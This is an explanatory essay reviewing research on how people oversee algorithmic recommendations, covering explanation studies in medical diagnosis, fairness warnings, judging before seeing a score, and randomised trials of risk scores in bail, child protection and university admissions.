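The biased model had lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11 points. The heatmaps recovered about two of those points, a difference that was not significant, according to the trade news site Healthcare Dive. Most of the drop in accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have.

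Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice, because the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the disease. But a doctor who sees a coloured collarbone still has to work out that the bones reveal age, that the model is using age in place of disease, and that the prediction is therefore worthless for this patient. Real bias is usually subtler, which would make this harder. On the other hand, participants saw only six AI predictions each, in a web survey, so they had little chance to learn how the model behaves.

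### Medical results since 2023

Later work mostly confirms that heatmaps add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction and 88.5 per cent with both a prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) gave 28 breast cancer clinicians increasing amounts of explanation and found that more explanation did not always improve trust or diagnosis.

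*Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared written explanations with heatmaps in a simulated clinical setting and found that the written ones led people to over-rely on the AI's advice. Explanations helped when they and the advice were both correct or both wrong, but a correct explanation of wrong advice misled people into agreeing with it. This could happen to Tomas if the screen correctly showed that Dana's payslip was missing but wrongly flagged her claim as containing an error.

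Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the best result for explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each. One group had no help, and the others saw output from GPT-4, now an old language model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12 percentage points more accurate than those without help and seven points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis alone. Those who saw the ranked list were not significantly more accurate than those without help.

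Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helps physicians find and correct its errors, but their figures on wrong advice lend little support to this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30 per cent of the time when they saw the reasoning and 25 to 31 per cent without it. With the ranked list, they followed a wrong first choice 63 to 80 per cent of the time.

Part of the gain may have come from better advice, since the model was right in 80 per cent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75 per cent when it gave only a diagnosis. The advantage of the reasoning format remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. It disappeared when the researchers considered only cases where the model was equally right or wrong in all formats, though that comparison excludes many cases where the format could have mattered.

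Explanations can therefore improve accuracy without making reviewers better judges of the AI. If the AI is right more often than the reviewer, anything that makes the reviewer agree with it more will raise average accuracy. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises this doubt about earlier studies that reported gains, and argues that an explanation's value depends on whether it lets people check the answer. The law students who reviewed default judgments could do this by looking up the passages their assistant cited, but a doctor shown a heatmap has nothing comparable to look up.

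An explanation can also make people reconsider the case itself. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, members of the public interpreted radiology reports. On some tasks that both the AI and people without it got wrong, people who saw the explanation of the AI's wrong answer reached the right one.

### Explanations and unfair decisions

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023) tested whether explanations make decisions fairer as well as more accurate. Participants read short biographies, saw an AI's recommendation, and decided what each person's occupation was. The explanation highlighted the words that had supposedly influenced the AI, which were gendered in one version and relevant to the job in another.

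When the highlighted words were gendered, participants suspected bias and overrode the AI more often. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas article by Gallaga, puts the increase at 4.5 percentage points. But the participants' overrides were no more accurate. People followed the AI more when the highlighted words made it seem fair and less when the words made it seem unfair, whether or not its prediction was right. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that such explanations are not a reliable way to make decisions fairer.

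A developer could exploit this, because the list of influential inputs will look fair if a model relies on a proxy for gender that seems relevant to the job. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations helped people notice when a model used a protected characteristic directly, but not when it used a proxy. In both cases, people who saw explanations tended to agree more with the biased model. When the model used a proxy, telling people about the bias, or about the link between the proxy and the protected characteristic, made their decisions fairer.

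A newer experiment appears to show that charts of a model's bias can reduce unfairness. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans to grant or deny parole to people whose profiles were adapted from COMPAS records. The researchers adjusted the records so that each sex and ethnic group had the same reoffending rate. Participants made decisions alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart showing how far the AI favoured one ethnic group and which inputs contributed to this. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the charts.

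Overall accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent. The gap between a participant's accuracy for black and for white candidates averaged 27 percentage points when participants worked alone, 17 with the AI and 11 with the charts. The gap between the sexes fell similarly.

The unequal numbers of decisions could explain this more simply. Participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the charts. Daish and colleagues measured each participant's gap as an absolute difference, so chance errors in either direction add to it, and they add more when there are fewer decisions. An unbiased person who is right 60 per cent of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over eight decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32, which is close to the gaps measured in the experiment. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged the effect of the unequal numbers to be non-significant,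 but this calculation suggests that it could account for nearly all of the improvement. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers of decisions would show whether it does.

### Judging before seeing the output

Tomas could decide about Dana's claim before seeing the score. Psychologists call such steps *cognitive forcing* because they make a person think about the evidence before a machine's answer can influence them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI.

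In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested human oversight with an AI that got steadily worse. The paper describes the 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The others were 19 junior doctors and 11 experienced ones.

Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal. The instructions described an AI that had been right 96 per cent of the time in testing. The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The researchers edited the AI's recommendations so that nine were right in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something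 had gone wrong.

Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Everyone could replay the recordings as often as they liked.

Accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. In the first block, participants would have done better by copying the AI. In the later blocks they beat the AI by rejecting some of its mistakes, but they did worse than the people who judged first had done before seeing any recommendation.

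Judging first did not help. In the last block, participants who judged before seeing the recommendation were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw it first. The pattern across the blocks differed significantly between the groups. But each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely, so the gap in the last block could still be due to chance, and the evidence that judging first did harm is weaker than the evidence that it did not help.

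Among people who judged the sounds before seeing the AI's answer, initial answers did not get significantly worse over the four blocks, even when the pictures no longer matched the sounds. They could still classify the sounds, but they changed correct answers to agree with the failing AI. Their confidence in their initial answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI.

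Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's declining reliability without prompting, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. The published procedure doesn't mention telling participants the right answers, and without them it is hard to tell a failing AI from a run of difficult recordings. Wang and Baiocchi cite experiments in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical of it later, whereas the AI in this experiment was most reliable at the start.

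By contrast, participants in the third apartment experiment estimated each price before they saw the model. Those who then saw its formula corrected its large mistakes better than participants in the first two experiments had. This compares separate experiments, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised test. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people noticed the unusual number of bathrooms because they looked at the apartment before the formula distracted them.

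The heart-sound AI displayed only "normal" or "abnormal", so participants had no extra detail to distract them. They had heard the heart sounds themselves but lacked confidence in their interpretation. A faint murmur is a matter of judgement, so it is a less obvious reason to reject a prediction than an extra bathroom is to reject a price. Someone estimating a price can also move part of the way towards the model's estimate, whereas someone choosing between normal and abnormal can only keep their answer or change it.

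If these differences explain the results, judging a claim before seeing the score should help Tomas when he would otherwise overlook something obvious, such as the accountant's letter. It should help less when he has read everything and is still unsure. Recording his first answer also lets the office see how often the score changes his mind and, if it checks those claims, whether those changes were correct.

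The heart-sound trial differed from hospital practice. Real systems rarely fall from 90 per cent accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and hospital doctors can examine the patient. Because the blocks always came in the same order, tiredness may also have contributed to the decline, and nobody can separate the effect of the worst recommendations from that of the mismatched pictures.

### Warnings and training

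A general warning that AI makes mistakes does not help reviewers identify which answers to doubt. In the experiment with images of dark and light cells, most people noticed the AI's errors even without a warning. The European HR and banking professionals made discriminatory choices even after a more specific warning. Warnings worked better when they gave people a fact they would not have worked out themselves, such as the link between a proxy and a protected group, or pointed out a particular unusual apartment.

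To give such a warning, the office must know where its model is weak. If an audit has found that correct claims from people with irregular earnings are often held, the screen can display a warning to Tomas when such a claim comes up. He would still need a way to tell which of these claims are correct.

The evidence on training is more limited. The law students did well after training, but all of them received it, so the trial cannot show how much it contributed. The implicit-association test in the American hiring experiment had no clear effect on how closely participants followed the tool. Schlicker and colleagues recommend testing cognitive forcing again after dedicated training that explains the reviewer's role.

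### Feedback

Reviewers might also learn when to trust a model if they found out which decisions had turned out to be right, but experiments seldom give them this feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled, which they count as 74 studies, in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. Only ten studies gave participants the correct answer after each case in at least some conditions. A typical experiment had about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback.

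Berger and colleagues compared how well people and AI did together with how well the better of the two did alone. They expressed the difference in standard deviations, with a positive number meaning that the combination did better.

| Did participants see explanations and feedback? | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

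Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. One possible reason is that explanations show people patterns in the AI's predictions, and people need feedback to learn which patterns to trust. For example, a doctor who several times sees highlighted bones next to a diagnosis, and learns each time that the diagnosis was wrong, may start to distrust that pattern.

This result is promising, but the evidence for it is weak. The interval for the combination of explanations and feedback includes zero and is based on 24 measurements, compared with 148 for explanations alone. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks. The pattern still held when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies, one at a time.

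Feedback is also harder to provide in an office than in a laboratory. Berger and colleagues note that people learn poorly from late or noisy feedback. Tomas might hear about a wrongly held payment months later, if Dana appeals, and he would probably never hear about an erroneous claim he released. Random checks by staff would help if he heard the results promptly, but he would still learn more easily that the model is unreliable about payslips than that it treats two groups differently.

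### Second readers

A second reviewer might catch what the first one missed, but whether this helps depends on what happens when the two disagree. In the earlier example, a model gets 900 of 1,000 recommendations right and reviewers each correct 40 per cent of its errors. Suppose also that the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated.

| Correct recommendations that each reviewer overturns | One reviewer | Two reviewers, either can override | Two reviewers, both must agree to override |
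|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92.2% | 92.8% | 91.6% |
| 5% | 89.5% | 87.6% | 91.4% |

If either reviewer can override a recommendation, the two correct 64 errors instead of 40, but they also overturn nearly twice as many correct recommendations. This is an improvement only if both are careful. If both have to agree, they correct only 16 errors but overturn hardly any correct recommendations. The AI Act's rule for biometric matches follows the first approach, since one person's doubt is enough to stop a match. This makes sense where a false match could lead to an arrest and a missed match does less harm.

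Two officials who see the same score before they open the file will probably make some of the same mistakes, in which case the second official adds less than the table indicates. Discussion doesn't reliably solve this. Daish and colleagues cite research in which groups were less influenced by social bias than individuals, but also research in which groups put agreement ahead of accuracy.

Hospitals also use software as a second reader, so that doctors judge an image before they see the AI's output. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, doctors looked at 20 chest X-rays and decided whether each showed air around a lung, or answered that they were unsure and would order a CT scan. They then saw the AI's markings and said whether they would now order a scan. The paper's subtitle describes the AI as "redirecting rather than reducing" the use of scans, so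 any benefit to patients depends on who gets them.

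## Randomised trials in working agencies

An agency can test human review in its own offices by randomly choosing the cases for which officials see a model's output. One trial of this kind took place in a bail court and two in child protection agencies. A fourth, in university admissions, varied which of two scores staff saw.

### Why chance decides who sees the score

Dividing the cases at random avoids much of the selective labels problem, because researchers can tell whether a score reduces mistakes without counting every mistake. The same was true in the invented loan trial.

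The comparison has to happen live because of a difference between people and models that D'Amour describes. A researcher can run a model on last year's files and see exactly what it would have recommended, but can't do the same with Tomas. Once he has seen the score and decided Dana's claim, he can't decide it afresh without the score, and he may have acted on something he never wrote down.

The model's performance on its own remains hard to assess because the model decides no cases. A trial could let it decide them, but the law usually forbids this. In the Colorado county where one of the child protection trials took place, state law requires an investigation when someone makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and a low score. Researchers therefore have to estimate how the model would have done alone.

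Random access can also make the tool look less useful than it is, because officials who learn something from the scores may start to decide differently in the cases where they don't see one.

### The bail score in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a *signature bond*, a signed promise to return to court, or to require a cash deposit. The county tested the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that adds up points for three risks. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) lists the points.

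| Fact about the person | Missing court | New crime | New violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or under |
| Another charge was pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier conviction | 1 | 1, or 2 for both a misdemeanour and a felony | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | – | 1, or 2 for three or more | 1, or 2 for three or more |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
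| Missed court in the past two years | 2, or 4 for twice or more | 1, or 2 for twice or more | – |
| Missed court before that | 1 | – | – |
| Aged 22 or under | – | 2 | – |

Court staff convert each of the first two totals into a score from 1 to 6. Four or more points in the last column raise a flag for violence. The tool then recommends cash bail if there is a flag, if either score is 5 or 6, if the charge is one of several serious violent offences, or if another jurisdiction extradited the person. Otherwise it recommends a signature bond.

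Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction, and he missed a court date last year. The tool gives him four points for the risk that he will miss court, which convert to a score of 4, and seven points for the risk that he will commit a new crime, which convert to a score of 5. It therefore recommends cash bail. If he were 23, he would get only five points for new crime, which convert to a score of 4, and the tool would recommend a signature bond.

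The tool's points are public and the arithmetic is easy, so none of Burrell's forms of opacity applies. If opacity were the main reason reviewers use predictions badly, this tool should have been one of the easiest to use well.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only in even-numbered cases. Some of the same facts might still come up in the odd-numbered cases. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The lawyers sometimes added details, such as how long the person had lived in the area or whether they had a job.

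The table shows how the judge's decisions compared with the recommendations, which researchers could calculate for all 1,891 cases.

| Recommendation and decision | Judge without the printout | Judge with the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Tool recommends cash, judge requires only a signature | 195 | 162 |
| Tool recommends a signature, judge requires cash | 89 | 70 |
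| Total | 943 | 948 |

The judge's decisions differed from the recommendations in 30 per cent of cases without the printout, and agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points with it. The judge gave 705 signature bonds in each group, so the printout did not make the judge stricter or more lenient overall, but it slightly changed who received them.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that these changes did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate for any of the three risks. By a rough calculation from the counts that Imai and colleagues publish, the share of wrong decisions with the printout was 1.7 percentage points lower when judged by new crimes, 0.8 points higher when judged by missed court dates and 2.0 points higher when judged by violent crimes. The margin of error is roughly five to seven points each way, so the trial could have missed a modest gain.

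Imai and colleagues report suggestive evidence that the printout made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores, which widened an existing gap between men and women. The printout had little effect on racial differences. The tool does not use gender, so the wider gender gap, if real, came at least partly from how the judge used the scores. However, only 400 of the 1,891 people were women.

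### Would the bail score have done better alone?

The tool recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, and the judge required it in 25 per cent. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following every recommendation would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white people, without significantly reducing the number of people wrongly released. Llama 3, an older language model, was also harsher than the judge when they gave it the same facts.

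The result is clearest for violent crime. The judge required only a signature from 357 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail. Of all 1,410 people released on a signature, 80 committed a new violent crime. Even if all 80 were among the 357, the other 277 committed none, so for them cash bail would have been unnecessary to prevent violence.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the tool, which also recommends cash bail for people who seem likely to miss court or commit a non-violent crime. The judge may also have done better because the county set the tool's cut-offs too low, in which case the remedy might be to raise them. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* looks for better rules in the same data and finds that the tool could safely flag fewer people for violence if one gives a low enough weight to the harm of a new violent crime, but the data are too noisy to support changing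 the overall recommendation.

A larger limitation is that one judge heard all the cases, so the trial provides decent evidence about how that judge used the tool but very little about how other judges would. Angelova and colleagues found that most bail judges in another city did worse than an algorithm but some did not, so the choice of judge could easily change the result. The trial's published results are also interim and cover about 40 per cent of its cases.

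### The child protection trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* describes a trial in which about 170 social workers in a large Colorado county used a score from 1 to 20 that predicts whether a child will be removed from home. The economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran the trial with 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022. They revised their analysis in February 2026.

Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers discuss new reports. One member reads out the caller's account, others look up the family's history, and the team talks until everyone agrees whether to send an investigator. The teams investigate about 30 per cent of reports. The trial randomly assigned each household to have its score shown to the team or withheld, and a household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. Using the score was voluntary, but teams mentioned it in their notes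 in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, so they could also follow children whom the agency had not investigated. Their index combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, such as visits for injuries, drug exposure and emergencies that proper care might have prevented.

Children whose team could see the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injury. An index combining six measures fell by 0.05 standard deviations. If the score had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 20. The evidence for the fall in injuries alone is slightly weaker, and none of the six measures reaches the usual threshold for significance by itself. Grimon and Mills chose the six measures in advance but not the method of combining them, although other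 methods gave similar results.

The teams investigated as many families as before, and no more of the families with high scores, so they did not achieve this by following the score. Instead, they chose different children for other reasons. Among children whom the team decided not to investigate, later harm was lower when the team had seen the score. Random assignment had made the two groups equally risky at the start, so the teams had apparently become better at recognising which children they could safely leave alone. Among the children they did investigate, the share in whom the investigator discovered injuries rose from about 6 to 11 per cent. The investigators did not normally see the score, so they are unlikely to have found more injuries simply by looking harder.

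The score summarises several hundred facts that workers could otherwise look up themselves, mostly about past contact with the agency. Teams that saw the score wrote more in their notes about custody, siblings and what was new in the current report. The benefit was concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Grimon and Mills think the score helped by freeing workers from piecing together the family's history, so they could concentrate on the current allegation, which the model did not use. They cannot rule out that seeing any number would have reminded workers to consider the history.

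### Differences between groups in the Colorado trial

When teams could not see the score, they were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. They investigated both groups at similar rates when they could see it. Seeing a low score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children and rely less on a stereotype.

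This result is based on very few decisions. The trial included only 170 Black children, about 4 per cent of the total, and the smallest group in the comparison had 23. A team makes one decision for a whole household, and the average report lists more than two children, so those 23 children may represent only about ten decisions. Grimon and Mills found no sign that investigating fewer low-scoring Black children led to more harm, but with numbers this small they could easily have missed an increase.

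Their estimates also suggest that the score reduced racial, ethnic, sex and income gaps in harm by 50 to 80 per cent, but none of these reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four gaps combined. That result came from an error in how a software command handled the groups, and Grimon and Mills have corrected it.

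The researchers were not fully independent of the tool's developers. The Centre for Social Data Analytics built the tool and also supplied the scores and random assignments for the trial. The trial is part of a research programme run by Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the tool's development, and a colleague. Grimon and Mills registered the trial in advance and obtained the hospital records from the state's hospital association. Both steps make it harder for these connections to influence the results, but a replication by an unconnected team would still be valuable.

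### Estimating what the Colorado score would have done alone

To estimate how the score would have performed without workers, Grimon and Mills imagined a rule that selects the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores for investigation. They applied this rule to the families whose teams had not seen a score, which produced four groups.

| | Rule would investigate | Rule would not investigate |
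|---|---|---|
| Workers investigated | Use the recorded outcome | Assume the child would have done just as well without an investigation |
| Workers did not investigate | Assume that an investigation would have reduced harm by a chosen amount | Use the recorded outcome |

The assumption in the top right favours the score, because it means that dropping an investigation under the rule never harms a child. Even so, workers who saw the score did better than the rule unless an investigation reduces harm by at least one standard deviation. That effect would be implausibly large, about twice the difference in harm between children the agency removed from home during the trial and those it did not.

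However, the difference between the workers and the rule is not statistically significant. *Better Together?* concludes that people with the score would outperform the score alone, which is probably true, but this comparison can't establish it. The rule is also a weak benchmark because it doesn't use the caller's allegation. A model that also used the allegation might do considerably better.

The rule would also have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided workers did, and Grimon and Mills found no sign that this would have protected those children better. In this respect the workers seem to have corrected for a bias in the score, because they considered the current report as well as how often the agency had dealt with the family before.

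A milder alternative would keep the workers but require an investigation above a certain score, as Allegheny County has done. The estimates suggest that such a rule would have little benefit. The highest-scoring children whom teams did not investigate later suffered much more harm than average when teams had no score, but most of that excess disappeared once teams had the score, even without the rule.

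### The trial in Northampton County

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a similar trial with 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which child protection cases need closer scrutiny. For randomly selected cases, the supervisors received a risk score along with the usual records.

These supervisors acted on the score more directly than the Colorado teams. Children with the highest predicted risk received more services and entered foster care more often, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes.

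A drop in later reports is a less direct sign of safety than a drop in injuries. A child in foster care lives with different adults and may meet different teachers and neighbours, so reports could fall partly because different people are watching. In Colorado, the score had no clear effect on later reports, although hospital visits fell. Grimon and Mills argue that report counts are a noisy measure because they depend so much on who does the reporting. Still, it is encouraging that a second agency improved the measure it tracked without visibly widening racial gaps.

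### Two scores for the same applicant

In admissions, no later event shows whether a decision was correct. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, therefore asked only whether decisions depend on arbitrary features of a model. They worked with a selective American university whose staff see a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The score estimates how likely the university would have been to admit the applicant, based on its past decisions.

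Deliberately lowering some applicants' scores would be unethical, so Lee and colleagues built two models with the same method and the same kinds of information. They trained one on one year of applications and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 73 per cent of the 19,545 applicants. The admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random.

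When the models' scores differed, showing officers the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. Larger differences did not produce consistently larger effects. Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw had little effect on their decisions.

This conclusion needs care because the university admitted so few applicants. Among those on whom the models disagreed, it admitted about 4.0 per cent when officers saw the lower score and 4.4 per cent when they saw the higher one. The margin of error allows for an increase of about one percentage point, which would improve an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. The experiment rules out the possibility that officers simply follow the score, but some applicants could still miss out on a place because officers happened to see the lower one.

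The experiment also does not show why the score had so little effect. The officers may have largely ignored it, or they may have used it but disregarded small differences. If they ignored it, they protected applicants from arbitrary variation but gained nothing from the model. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because every officer saw a score for every applicant. It cannot show whether the decisions were fair either, since both models learned from the university's past choices and could share the same bias.

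### Why the results differ

The child protection scores seem to have improved decisions, while the bail score did not. No trial randomly varied the features of its setting, so any explanation of the difference is partly a guess. The bail trial was also smaller and relied on one judge, which may account for some of the difference.

One plausible reason is the amount of work the score saves. The bail tool summarises nine facts, which a judge can read in a minute and may already know. The Colorado tool summarises several hundred, and a team that has to search for them has less time to think about the allegation. The benefits office's model is like the bail tool if Tomas can see everything relevant on Dana's form. It is like the Colorado tool if he would otherwise have to search through years of correspondence.

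All the reviewers had information that the models lacked, but in Colorado it was easiest to tell which information the model had used. The model there used the family's past and nothing about the current report, so workers could add the new allegation without wondering whether the score already included it. But the Dane County tool counts whether the current charge is violent. A judge who reads a police report of violence and then sees a high score might count the same fact twice, as did the radiologists who treated the AI's reading as independent evidence.

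Time and discussion may have helped too. A quarter of the Colorado discussions lasted at least 15 minutes, and the score's benefits were largest in those, though long discussions are also a sign of difficult cases. Several people had to agree, so a colleague could correct a worker who misread the score. Larger teams reduced some differences between groups more than smaller teams did, but they did not clearly reduce harm more, and team size was not randomised. Supervisors in Northampton County also made good use of a score, so a team meeting like Colorado's may not be essential.

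The Colorado workers also knew what their score meant. Before the trial, they practised on examples that showed when to disregard it, such as a family with a long history and a new report that did not amount to abuse or neglect. At the end, supervisors correctly recalled that the score summarised history and did not cover every future danger. The judge in Dane County received three scores and a recommendation that combined them using cut-offs, so it is less clear what a judge who disagrees with the tool is disagreeing with.

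The tool that helped was the more opaque of the two. The Colorado workers saw no explanation of why a child's score was high or low, and an agreement between the county and the developers keeps the model's final list of factors confidential. By contrast, the judge could have checked every point by hand. This suggests that reviewers may benefit more from a clear account of what a prediction covers and leaves out than from seeing its formula.

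## Records of overrides in courts, child protection and recruitment

Few agencies have run trials like those in Dane County and Colorado, but many record the score in each case, the official's decision and what happened afterwards. These records are hard to interpret because officials choose which cases to override. If most of the claims that Tomas releases against the recommendation turn out to be correct, he may be a good judge of claims, or he may override only in easy cases.

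Researchers look for events that happen to divide cases into comparable groups. Some courts give each defendant to whichever judge is on duty, so different judges see similar people. Sometimes a new rule applies only to scores below a cut-off, and people just above the cut-off show roughly what would have happened without the rule. In one county, a technical fault showed child protection workers wrong scores, which would have been unethical to do on purpose. Researchers could then see whether the workers followed the scores or the facts of each case.

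### Sixty-two bail judges

The bail court that Angelova and colleagues studied is open day and night, and judges cover it in shifts. A defendant's judge depends largely on the time of arrest, so the assignment is close to random among people arrested at the same time. The records cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020.

The judges overrode the algorithm in 18 per cent of cases. They detained 12 per cent of the people it recommended releasing and released 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining. Because it recommended detention in only about 16 per cent of cases, the two kinds of override were about equally common. The judges did take its recommendations into account, since the release rate dropped by almost 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changes from release to detention.

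The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, compared with the rate under an algorithm that released the same number of people. That is roughly 300 extra cases of misconduct a year.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69 per cent of the judges did worse than if they had picked the people to release at random. The misconduct rate among people whom the judges released was 15.9 per cent, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if they had released everybody. The rate among those released should have been the lower of the two if the judges had been detaining the riskiest people. But the 14.7 per cent is an extrapolation with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, so the comparison with random release is much less certain than the finding that most judges did worse than the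 algorithm.

Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new crimes, violent crimes, and misconduct weighted by its cost to society. They needed this check because a judge who worries mainly about violence might accept more missed court dates, and would then look inaccurate on a measure that counts both equally. The less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness either. About a third of the judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk, and the more accurate judges tended to be in this group.

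This court may give judges little chance to do better, however. They usually decide from the written report before the hearing. The hearing takes place by video and lasts less than five minutes, and judges rarely ask the defendant anything. The information they have that the algorithm lacks is mostly a few extra lines on the same page as the score. A judge who questioned the defendant might learn more that is relevant, but also more that is irrelevant.

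### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues found that about 10 per cent of the judges did better than the algorithm. These judges' success was probably not just luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too.

These judges would be hard to identify in advance. Years of experience, sex, race, political party, having a law degree and having been a prosecutor did not predict who they were. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but that result is barely statistically significant and, with so many traits tested, might be due to chance.

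The better judges also overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. A court therefore could not tell from override rates which judges to trust.

To find out why some judges did better than others, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' own decisions from the recorded facts. It imitated the judges' habits but had none of their private information. The better judges outperformed their imitations, so their private information apparently helped. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that they used their private information badly or inconsistently.

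The weaker judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little, and too little to the aggravating factors that pretrial officers had noted, which predict more. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they also detained more low-risk defendants, but misconduct did not detectably fall. In a survey, the weaker judges said that demographic factors such as race mattered more to their money bail decisions, while the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

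The weaker judges also set money bail more often, while the better judges more often required treatment or counselling as a condition of release. Money bail frees the defendants who can pay, who may not be the ones who are safe to release.

Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which private information to use and restricting the discretion of those who use it badly. The first idea seems easier to carry out. Their method estimates fairly well how many judges do worse than the algorithm, but its estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise for a court to decide whose discretion to restrict.

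### A recommendation without a new prediction

In June 2011, Kentucky began advising bail judges not to require money bail from defendants with a low or moderate predicted risk. Judges already had these predictions, and the way they were calculated did not change. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the new policy to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it. If a recommendation matters only because it informs judges about risk, adding one to a prediction they already have should not change their decisions.

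After the state added recommendations in low- and moderate-risk cases, lenient decisions in those cases rose by about 50 per cent relative to high-risk cases, which received no recommendation. Part of that rise may have occurred because the new policy also required judges to consider the prediction, which some had been ignoring.

To estimate how often judges had used the prediction before the change, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the prediction changes but the recommendation does not. Judges had apparently used it in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the cases in which they had not, Albright concludes that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off.

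A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Some defendants faced only misdemeanour charges and had no previous convictions, pending cases or missed court dates. Judges hardly needed an algorithm to recognise these people as low-risk, yet lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes who takes the blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is public, but the judge takes less of the blame if the state recommended release. The data fit this explanation but do not show the judges' motives. Some judges may simply have taken the recommendation as what the state now wanted.

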